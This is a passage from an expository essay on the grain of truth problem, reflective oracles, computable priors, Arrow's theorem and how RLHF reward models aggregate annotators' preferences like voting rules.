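The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are each a best response to the others. The only one in this game is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, because anyone who can predict the other player's coin can win.

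In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players might arrive at an equilibrium by learning. Suppose two Bayesians play the same game repeatedly, and their beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning that each starts by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. The players then learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium.

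The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. A player starts with beliefs over some class of strategies and chooses a best response to those beliefs. If that response lies outside the class, an opponent who considered the same class assigned it zero probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

Some small classes of strategies have this property. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players repeat the game, one such class consists of the strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", where t may be infinite. The class contains a best response to any mixture of its strategies. But it loses this property if we add tit-for-tat,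 which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

Nachbar shows what goes wrong in repeated matching pennies. Each player believes that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin each round, and gives each possibility some positive probability. A player who sees a long run of heads should start to exploit it, but none of these three strategies reacts to the other player's moves. The best response is therefore a different strategy, such as assuming that the other player will keep showing whatever they showed in the first round. If both players do this, their play follows a fixed pattern from the second round onwards, which looks nothing like random play, and each is using a strategy that the other had ruled out.

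Adding more strategies to the class doesn't help. For any deterministic strategy, there is another that beats it in every round and is hardly more complicated, since it only has to run the first strategy and show the side of the coin that defeats it. A class that leaves out such simple variations is suspiciously narrow. If the class includes them, a player's strategy can be optimal only if the player was already so sure of not meeting the strategy that beats it that they could never learn to predict that strategy. Randomizing doesn't help either, because a random strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it might produce is also a best response. The argument resembles Putnam's, with an opponent in place of the sequence that defeats the forecaster.

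The published version, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), concludes that in many repeated games, optimizing players with suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy the other was certain they would not choose. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to a larger class of games.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what the players believe or how they learn. They change the prizes in matching pennies. Depending on the coins, player A wins an ice cream or a milk shake from B, or B wins a coke or a bag of chips from A. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes.

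Suppose that B, after ten rounds, expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. If B shows heads, B expects a 12.7% chance of buying the ice cream and an 87.3% chance of winning the chips. If B shows tails, B expects a 12.7% chance of winning the coke and an 87.3% chance of buying the milk shake. A strictly rational B will toss a coin only if these two gambles are worth exactly the same to B. If B's tastes are random draws from a continuous range, the chance of a tie is zero. The chance of a tie in any round of the game is also zero, because only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, and each leads to one prediction.

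So, with probability 1, neither player ever randomizes. But if both players predicted well, the loser would have foreseen the loss and shown the other side of the coin, so at least one of them must be predicting badly. Foster and Young prove that this failure persists even when players plan ahead. An onlooker might still see heads about half the time, so the players' overall behavior can be regular even though they can't predict each other.

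*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) weakens what players must be able to learn. Nachbar required them to be able to learn every strategy in the class, but they only need to be able to learn optimal strategies to converge to equilibrium. Norman shows that this is possible in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games, where players want to make matching choices. This suggests that some of the original conflict came from requiring players to learn strategies they would never rationally use.

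### Oracles that may toss a coin

Leike and colleagues' solution relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle takes questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins and query the oracle, including about itself.

Let T be a program that asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Either definite answer would be wrong, just as every value P could assign to the sentence about Q was wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which here is one half. If it answers yes half of the time, T outputs 1 half of the time, so the true probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

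The oracle also has some freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. In between, it can assign the missing 0.2 to either output. In effect, the oracle turns every program into one that always produces an output, with definite probabilities.

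Programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle can play every strategy that ordinary programs can. To solve the grain of truth problem, the class of all strategies that programs with the oracle can play must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that class.

1. A program can list all the programs that use the oracle, and the oracle turns each of them into a proper strategy. A program with access to the oracle can therefore hold a belief that gives every strategy in the class a positive probability.
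2. Given such a belief, the program can estimate the expected value of each action as accurately as it likes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Estimates alone aren't enough to choose an action, because two values may be equal and no amount of extra accuracy will confirm it. The program therefore builds another program that outputs 1 with probability (a − b + 1)/2, where a and b are the values of the two actions, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half.
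4. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must answer yes and the program takes the first action. If a and b are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may answer at random. The program then picks an action at random, which is fine because both are optimal.

In matching pennies, this random choice gives the players something to learn. They ask the oracle whether heads or tails is better. When the two are exactly tied, the oracle answers at random, and its answers produce the mixture of heads and tails that makes the two options tie. The players therefore randomize without aiming to. If they care little enough about future rounds, they end up playing almost as if they were tossing fair coins.

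The earlier impossibility theorems still hold, but this class of strategies doesn't satisfy their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that the random one might happen to imitate. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy for which this fails. In round t, it queries the oracle about what the tth program on a list would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on that list, so the new strategy is certain to differ from it in some round.

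Foster and Young's argument requires that players' tastes, expressed as payoffs, can be any real number, whereas the new theorems cover games whose payoffs a program can compute. There are only countably many such games, so a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them. Someone who thinks that people's tastes vary continuously can therefore accept both results and regard Foster and Young's as the one that describes people. The restriction to computable payoffs is easier to accept for artificial agents, because their payoffs are numbers stored in a computer.

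### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage k, it has approximate answers to the first k questions, and it runs the programs mentioned in those questions for k steps to check whether any answer is already wrong. If every way of extending the table fails this test, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program can go back to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

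The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to its agents but didn't construct the strategies needed to prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, construct them. They prove that Bayesian players who know what repeated game they are playing, but not each other's strategies, will eventually play roughly as they would in an approximate equilibrium. They also correct the earlier paper's remark that the players must know the others are Bayesians.

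If the players don't know the game, Bayesian learning can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, which happens two thirds of the time, so the second could do better by switching to tails. But each player's prior gives a very high probability to getting zero reward forever if it ever departs from its habit, so the players never experiment and never find out that this belief is wrong.

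The remedy is Thompson sampling, an old method for making a learner explore. The player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues show that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game with any number of players. For any ε above zero, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players needn't know at the start that there are other players.

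The theorem uses two of the weakenings, since it allows an error of ε and holds only in the limit. It doesn't give a time by which the players will be doing well. The strategies are also only limit-computable, so a player who has to choose a coin today can't be sure they have worked out their strategy's choice.

A more important limitation for interpreting the result is that all the players have to use the same reflective oracle, and there are many different ones. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Nachbar wanted to know whether players could reach an equilibrium through play alone, without coordinating their beliefs beforehand. A shared oracle is a form of prior coordination, because it settles in advance how everyone will resolve exact ties. The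 new results therefore solve the grain of truth problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it, but they don't fully meet Nachbar's challenge.

### A universal prior and its approximations

Solomonoff's predictor shows how weakening can fail. It gives weight to every computable hypothesis, and more weight to those expressed by shorter programs. Its supporters hope this makes it a universal starting point for learning, free of anyone's personal assumptions.

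One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In most languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, but someone could design a language in which the reverse is true. Supporters reply that enough evidence will overcome the effect of this choice. If a program that translates between two languages is 100 bits long, switching languages can lower a hypothesis's prior probability by at most a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰, which is huge but fixed. More precisely, the two priors assign probability zero to the same events, and a standard theorem then implies that their predictions almost surely converge.

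The other objection is that no program in any language can compute the predictor. Supporters reply that a program can approximate the predictor, for instance by limiting how long it searches for short programs.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that nobody can use both replies. Any usable approximation is a computable prior, and by Putnam's argument every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can generate. Different approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies.

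More evidence can increase the disagreement between two priors. For example, one prior might give a probability of one half to a source that produces only zeros and one half to a fair coin, while another gives probability one to the fair coin. After twenty zeros in a row, the odds of the constant source under the first prior are about a million to one, but the second prior still gives the next term an even chance of being 1. As more zeros appear, the probability that all the remaining terms will be 0 approaches one under the first prior and stays at zero under the second.

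An approximation that uses more computing time as more data come in is still a program, so some computable sequence defeats it too. We could instead admit only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. These would converge, but only because they all rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to rule out none.

A defender might instead treat the uncomputable prior as their real beliefs and the approximations as tools for finding out what those beliefs are. Neth doubts that any physical agent could do this, since it is unclear what would make it true that the agent had a prior it could neither represent nor act on. The answer depends on what it takes to have a belief, which is a hard question. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the defender, because two agents with different approximations would make different choices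 whatever their "real" priors were.

Neth's argument shows only that two approximations might diverge, not that they will. People who expect the world to contain only fairly simple patterns may accept approximations that can all learn those patterns. But that expectation is an assumption about the world, and a universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

The same doubt applies to reflective oracles. A program can approximate the strategies of Wyeth and colleagues as closely as we like, given enough time, but their theorems concern players who use the exact oracle. Players who stop the approximation at some stage are using ordinary programs, and Nachbar's theorem covers the class of strategies that ordinary programs can play, even when the programs can toss coins. Nobody has shown that players who use the approximation still have a grain of truth.

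### Whether closer is better

Getting as close as we can to an ideal that no one can reach is not always best, although people who defend such ideals often advise it. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economics in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If an economy has to meet several conditions to be as good as possible, and something prevents it from meeting one of them, it is in general no longer best to meet the others.

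Suppose a monopolist sells 60 tons of a chemical a year, where competing firms would sell 100. Two conditions for an ideal market are that firms compete and that they pay for the pollution they cause. Suppose also that no government can enforce the second condition, and that the best output, taking the pollution into account, is 50 tons. Breaking up the monopoly would meet the first condition but make things worse, because output would rise from 60 tons to 100.

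Reasoners face the same problem. No program can match an ideal Bayesian's coherence with arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant found that if a program still updates on theorems by Bayes' theorem, as the ideal does, its beliefs may never converge. A logical inductor departs from the ideal in both respects, and its beliefs do converge. Lipsey and Lancaster's result doesn't imply that the remaining conditions are always worth abandoning, though. Eisenstat's prior keeps Bayes' theorem and also converges, but it learns less. We have to work out in each case how the requirements interact.

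Some violations are worse than others. Lopez-Wild complains that if rationality means full coherence, everybody is irrational, and there is no interesting difference between a careful planner and someone who decides by tea leaves. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel answers this kind of complaint with a theory of degrees of incoherence, which measures how far a person's probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones. She argues that people gain more of the benefits of coherence as that distance shrinks.

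The person who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain faces a sure loss of 20 cents. If they lower both probabilities to 0.55, the sure loss falls to 10 cents, and at 0.5 each it disappears. Their accuracy also improves. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The total penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505 and then to 0.5, whether or not it rains.

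However, some ways of becoming coherent can make a person less accurate. The same person could become coherent by keeping 0.6 for rain and lowering "no rain" to 0.4. If it then stays dry, the penalty is 0.72, worse than before. With this measure of inaccuracy, moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities lowers the penalty whatever turns out to be true. Staffel's approach therefore has an answer to the problem of the second best, as long as the person can tell what the nearest coherent probabilities are.

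Anyone can check that their probabilities for rain and no rain are coherent by seeing whether they add up to 1. With arithmetic, finding the nearest coherent probabilities may require already knowing the answer. Suppose a gambler is 99% sure that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 because 7 is their lucky number, while a sensible person gives it 10%. The gambler is closer to coherence on this question if the digit is a 7, and the sensible person is closer if it isn't. Distance from coherence measures how well each of them did, but neither can use it to decide what to believe before doing the calculation.

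For this reason, Demski argues that limited reasoners need rules for updating as well as an ideal to approach. A reasoner that is coherent with arithmetic gives every theorem probability 1 from the beginning, so it never learns one. Imitating it doesn't show a limited reasoner how much a new proof should change its other beliefs, or what to expect of a conjecture after checking a thousand cases. The market criterion comes closer to such a rule, because it applies to a whole series of revisions and penalizes patterns of error that a fast program could have noticed. But it still permits any prices on day 23. A reasoner that has to make an important decision that day also needs a short-run standard, and nobody yet has one for arithmetic that is both demanding and possible to meet.

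## Combining many people's preferences

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn several people's rankings of the same options into one ranking for the group. Unlike the limits on logical priors, which come from what programs can compute, it applies even with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what everybody wants.

Three people and three options are enough to cause trouble. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which Ana, Bob and Carla rank three colors from best to worst:

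- Ana: red, blue, green
- Bob: green, red, blue
- Carla: blue, green, red

Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla vote on two colors at a time. Red beats blue by two votes to one (Ana and Bob), blue beats green (Ana and Carla), and green beats red (Bob and Carla). Each person has a sensible ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. None of the three colors is a Condorcet winner, the theorists' term for an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes.

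### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take one ranking from each person and return a ranking for the group. He wanted them to meet five requirements:

- Unrestricted preferences: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- Collective rationality: the group's ranking compares every two options (ties are fine) and is transitive.
- Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
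- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences automatically become the group's, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. With only two options, majority voting meets them all.

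Dropping any one requirement removes the conflict. Majority voting violates only collective rationality. Ranking the options alphabetically, whatever people think, violates only the Pareto principle, and copying Ana's ranking violates only the ban on dictators. Borda counting, a points system, violates only independence. Majority voting meets all the other requirements if we give up the first and assume that people's preferences fit a suitable pattern.

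The usual proof shows that a rule meeting the first four requirements must have a dictator. Call a set of people decisive if, for any options x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does, regardless of what everyone else thinks. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set.

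1. Split the decisive set into two camps. Let everyone in the first have Ana's ranking, everyone in the second have Carla's, and everyone outside the set have Bob's.
2. Both camps prefer blue to green, so the group ranks blue above green.
3. Suppose the group ranks red above green. Only Ana's camp prefers red to green, so it has prevailed against everyone else.
4. Suppose instead that the group does not rank red above green. Since blue is above green, transitivity puts blue above red. Only Carla's camp prefers blue to red, so it has prevailed against everyone else.
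5. Take the case where Ana's camp prevailed. By independence, it will prevail on red against green whenever everyone else disagrees with it, wherever people put blue.
6. Its power spreads to other pairs. Let the camp rank red first, green second and blue third, and let everyone else put green first. The group ranks red above green by step 5 and green above blue by the Pareto principle, so it ranks red above blue. The people outside the camp could have ranked red and blue either way, so by independence the camp alone decides that red beats blue. Similar arguments cover every other pair, and the same reasoning works for Carla's camp.

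One of the camps is therefore decisive. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive set until it contains one person, who is a dictator. The argument relies most on independence, which lets us extend a camp's victory in one special case to every case.

### The ways out and their costs

One way to avoid majority cycles is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose three people are setting a thermostat. Their ideal temperatures are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Then 20 degrees beats any other setting in a majority vote. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters they never produce a majority cycle. But everyone's preferences must be single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. No ordering works for Ana, Bob and Carla, because whichever color goes in the middle,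 one of them ranks it last. Even with thermostats, cycles can return if people also care about a second dimension, such as the heating bill.

Another approach is to ask how strongly people prefer one option to another. A group that has everyone's utilities on a common scale can add them up. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, point out that this requires comparing both the gaps within each person's preferences and the levels of utility between people. The first comparison alone doesn't help, and the second alone allows only rules that are almost dictatorial. With both, a weighted sum of utilities works, and a theorem of John Harsanyi's gives a separate reason for using one. But someone has to supply the numbers and justify comparing one person's with another's, and people gain by exaggerating their own.

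Borda counting keeps plain rankings but drops independence. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favorite, one to the next and none to the last. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider five voters. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If green had not been an option, blue would have won, because three of the five voters prefer it to red.

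Dropping independence also rewards dishonesty. If the three who like blue best pretend to like red least, blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Doyle and Wellman treat this as a reason to keep independence, because when a rule rewards such tactics, people's stated rankings no longer show what they want.

The group can also choose at random, using a maximal lottery. The lottery is defined by a game in which two players each name a color, and the player whose color more voters prefer wins the difference in votes from the other. A maximal lottery is a way of naming colors at random that no opponent can beat on average. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each color a probability of 1/3. If red instead beat blue by 20 votes, blue beat green by 40 and green beat red by 60, the probabilities would be 1/3 for red, 1/2 for blue and 1/6 for green. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery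 always picks it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt's 2020 theorem that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind that meets versions of Arrow's main requirements adapted to random choice. The group has to accept that the same preferences can lead to different outcomes on different days. The randomness also protects minorities less than one might expect, since an option that 51% of people put first always wins. Choosing a random voter's favorite option would give the other 49% a proportional say, but it can select an option that everybody else detests.

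Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar impossibility theorem holds for rules that return a single winner or a set of acceptable options instead of a full ranking.

### Conflicts within one mind

The proof doesn't require the rankings to come from different people. Doyle and Wellman applied the theorem to default reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions that usually hold but that new information can overturn. Defaults often conflict. For example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Researchers had proposed criteria for resolving these conflicts, such as following the most specific rule or the most reliable statistics, and many hoped to combine the criteria into one universal theory.

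Doyle and Wellman treat each criterion as a voter that ranks possible states of belief, and a universal theory as a rule for combining the rankings. The Pareto principle requires the theory to respect any preference that no criterion opposes. The theory also can't have a dictator, because no known criterion is good enough to settle everything alone. Since a criterion may leave some states unranked, Doyle and Wellman also require conflict resolution, which means that if any criterion compares two states, the theory must compare them too, even if only to call them equally good. With this requirement, Arrow's proof still works when the criteria's rankings are incomplete.

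Default rules don't always produce rankings that follow a convenient pattern, as preferences about thermostats do. Doyle and Wellman read the default "assume R unless there is reason not to" as ranking believing R first, believing that R is false second, and having no view last. Using six unrelated statements, they construct three kinds of belief state and six such defaults, each of which ranks the three kinds in a different order, so that all six possible orders occur.

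A program could refuse to take sides when preferences conflict, but that can be irrational too. For example, suppose a hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay. If it is offered nearby hay and distant apples, and ignores both preferences because they conflict, it will starve. If the program does resolve conflicts and meets the other requirements, it has to use a strict order of priority. Each criterion then matters only when all those above it rank the options equally, so two lower-priority criteria can never outvote a higher one.

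This kind of dictatorship is less objectionable than the political kind, because a criterion has no interests, so overruling it is not unfair to it. Doyle and Wellman accept that a single master criterion would be fine if anyone had a good one. They object on practical grounds that designers would have to foresee every conflict and rank the criteria correctly in advance. They also consider Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many small agents. Assuming that strengths of preference are comparable is easier to defend for these agents than for abstract criteria, because some designs, such as neural networks, already represent strengths as numbers. Which requirement is easiest to give up therefore depends on what the rankings represent.

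### What reward models add up

A standard way to make a language model behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices by giving each response a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behavior.

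The method was designed for annotators who share one standard and make occasional mistakes. When they really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule it uses. The usual reward model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, predicts that a response with reward r beats one with reward s with probability

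σ(r − s) = 1/(1 + e^−(r − s)),

so a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons for a single prompt and the model can give each response any reward it likes. Then:

1. Raising a response's reward slightly changes the fitting error in proportion to the response's average predicted win rate minus its actual one. At the best fit the change is zero, so the two rates are equal for every response.
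2. The average predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the reward for every response. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher actual win rate against randomly drawn alternatives.

That win rate is the Borda score divided by the number of comparisons each option appears in. In the example with five voters, each option appears in ten comparisons, so the scores of 7, 6 and 2 points become win rates of 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green. A reward model trained on these voters scores red highest. Standard RLHF therefore avoids Arrow's theorem in one of the known ways, by dropping independence, although its designers were not trying to solve a voting problem.

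How the preference data is processed can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which puts any Condorcet winner first but ignores the size of the majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also respects Condorcet winners when only one person labels each comparison, in which case that person's label is trivially the majority.

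The failure of independence matters more for language models than for elections because models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Green stands directly below red in all five voters' rankings, as a slightly worse paraphrase of red would, and adding it made red win. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, reduce this effect by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors. Their method guarantees that adding a near-copy changes the rewards very little, but someone has to choose how to measure closeness. Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, though a near-copy can still affect them.

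### Overruling a unanimous vote

Borda counting at least meets the Pareto principle. A real reward model may not, because it calculates rewards from features of the responses and so can't set each response's reward independently.

Suppose a model scores responses by their amounts of detail and warmth, multiplying each by a weight. For 60% of annotators, a unit of warmth is worth 2 and a unit of detail −1. For the other 40%, the values are the other way round. They compare three pairs of responses equally often:

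- The first pair differs only by 0.1 units of detail, and 60% choose the less detailed response.
- The second differs only by one unit of warmth, and 60% choose the warmer response.
- In the third, one response has 0.01 units more of both, and everyone chooses it.

The difference in detail is so small that the model can fit the clear preference only with a large negative weight on detail. The best fit is about −2.0 for detail and 0.4 for warmth. The model therefore gives the lower reward to the response that everyone prefers in the third pair.

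Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, such failures can occur for a wide family of fitting methods, even with complete data on every pair. Borda counting doesn't solve the problem, because weighted sums can't always reproduce its rankings. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the 2024 paper recovers the guarantees by adapting a different voting rule to this setting.

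### How common cycles are

A single reward for each response can't represent a majority cycle, because a response would have to score higher than itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no cycles, such a reward can agree with the majority on every pair. They also study cases where at least three annotators independently draw their rankings from the same distribution, which may make all rankings equally likely or some responses more popular than others. In these cases, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

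The probability of a Condorcet winner also approaches zero as the number of responses grows, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds. With three annotators, it is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely.

These results are weaker evidence about real training than they first appear. People's rankings of actual responses have common causes, such as a response being false or rude, and a single cycle among thousands of mediocre responses does little harm. A cycle among the best responses is more serious, because RLHF will pick one of them arbitrarily.

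Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a language model without using rewards to produce responses that people prefer to those of any rival model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method's ideal result is a maximal lottery. Liu and colleagues show that if the model isn't penalized for drifting from its original behavior, it gives varied responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of these links between training methods and voting rules are not yet settled practice.

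### Samples of people and questions

The rules in Arrow's theorem take everyone's complete ranking as input, whereas training data contain only some people's judgements on some questions. A trained model also can't take every combination of positions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) builds both limits into the theory. A mechanism receives a random sample of judgements, each giving one person's ranking of the possible outcomes of one issue. It must then choose from a fixed set of candidates, each of which ranks the outcomes of every issue.

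Qiu's requirements only need to hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. The mechanism's input doesn't identify who gave which judgement, so no minority can dictate the result and Qiu doesn't need a separate ban on dictators. Qiu instead requires the mechanism to converge on an order for any two outcomes, unless people are split exactly evenly between them.

When every combination of rankings is a candidate and issues have at least three outcomes, convergence conflicts with the Pareto principle and independence. To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs and assumes that everyone in a bloc agrees. No two outcomes can then tie, so convergence forces the mechanism to act like one of Arrow's rules with each bloc as a voter. Convergence also rules out lotteries, since a mechanism that keeps choosing at random never converges.

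A stronger theorem covers limited sets of candidates. The order "x above y" is privileged if swapping x and y in any candidate that ranks y above x always gives another candidate. The conflict arises whenever privileged orders form a cycle through three or more outcomes of one issue. In Qiu's example, a jury can recommend acquittal, community service or prison. If one burglar stole less than another, it would be unfair to punish the first more harshly. The jury can always move the first burglar's recommendation towards leniency, but not always towards severity, so these fairness constraints create no cycle. If the jury also considers an unrelated fraud case, every swap is possible for that case, so the conflict arises. Conversely, for any pattern without such cycles, Qiu constructs a set of candidates for which some mechanism meets all three requirements. It remains open whether such a mechanism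 exists for every set with that pattern.

Preference data usually consist of issues with two outcomes. For such issues, Qiu shows that choosing the candidate that agrees with the most sampled judgements comes close to maximizing agreement with the whole population, if the sample is large enough for the variety of candidates. This doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, because the method can violate independence. If each pair of responses is an issue and the candidates must be consistent rankings, the verdict on one pair can depend on votes about other pairs.

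### How much welfare is lost

A rule that breaks some of Arrow's requirements might still make people well off on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure a method's loss by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that a user with utility function u prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. A higher β means that people more reliably choose what they like better. At β = 10, they choose the better option 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and nearly always when they differ by 1.

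Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Take β = 10 and a large number of responses, and suppose about 4.8% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining users give it 0 and every other response 0.01. The few who care a great deal then exactly balance the many who hardly care, so every pair of responses splits the votes evenly. The special response has an average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

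(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

Nash learning achieves this bound. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy loses the vote to any alternative whose average utility is higher by more than this factor. The Nash policy does at least as well in votes as any alternative, so even the policy with the highest average utility can't exceed it by more than that factor. Standard RLHF, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, has a worst-case factor of at least about β for large β and at most the square of this bound.

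When training limits how far the model can drift from the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. In one example, most users love response c, slightly like a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Annotators nearly always compare a or b with c, and rarely compare a with b. Because of the minority's votes, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b receives a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never produces c, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, RLHF will favor b even though a has a far higher average utility. Nash learning keeps its guarantee with such a limit.

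These are worst cases for a single prompt. The exponential example also requires annotators to see a mix of responses very different from the one the original model produces. When the two mixes match, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can still reach about β. The assumptions help in one respect. People make more mistakes when they care less, so the randomness in their choices reveals something about how strong their preferences are. If people always chose the response they liked better, the unavoidable distortion would grow with the number of responses.

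More informative questions would help too. According to Halpern and colleagues, if preferences meet certain structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out which types of people exist and in what proportions. Developers could then optimize for something other than the average, such as avoiding responses that one group hates. The time someone takes to answer also gives some information about how much they care.

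### A barrier or a list of options

Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that the theorems prevent any democratic procedure using RLHF from aligning one AI system with everybody. Besides Arrow's theorem, Mishra uses Amartya Sen's 1970 result that the Pareto principle conflicts with giving even two people each the final say over a private matter. In a version of Sen's own example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides about their own reading, the libertine reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the prude to read it instead.

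Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson. Arrow's theorem led to a huge literature on the effects of weakening his requirements, and designers can use it to learn the strengths and weaknesses of each voting rule. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe alignment from human feedback as a series of design choices. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, add that voting and preference training differ in ways that affect what the classic theorems imply. For example, an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model has to generalize to prompts and responses that nobody has judged.

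The second view fits the mathematics better. Arrow's theorem rules out a combination of requirements, each of which has a known alternative. A language model can also give different people different answers, which a government often can't. If Ana wants short replies and Bob wants long ones, nobody needs to combine their preferences. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Requests that affect others, such as one for help writing a defamatory letter about someone, still need a common policy.

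Violations may also be rare or mild enough to tolerate. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that majority voting gives nearly rational results when there are many voters. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives less reason for optimism when there are many options. Both conclusions depend on how people's preferences are distributed, which has to be determined from data.

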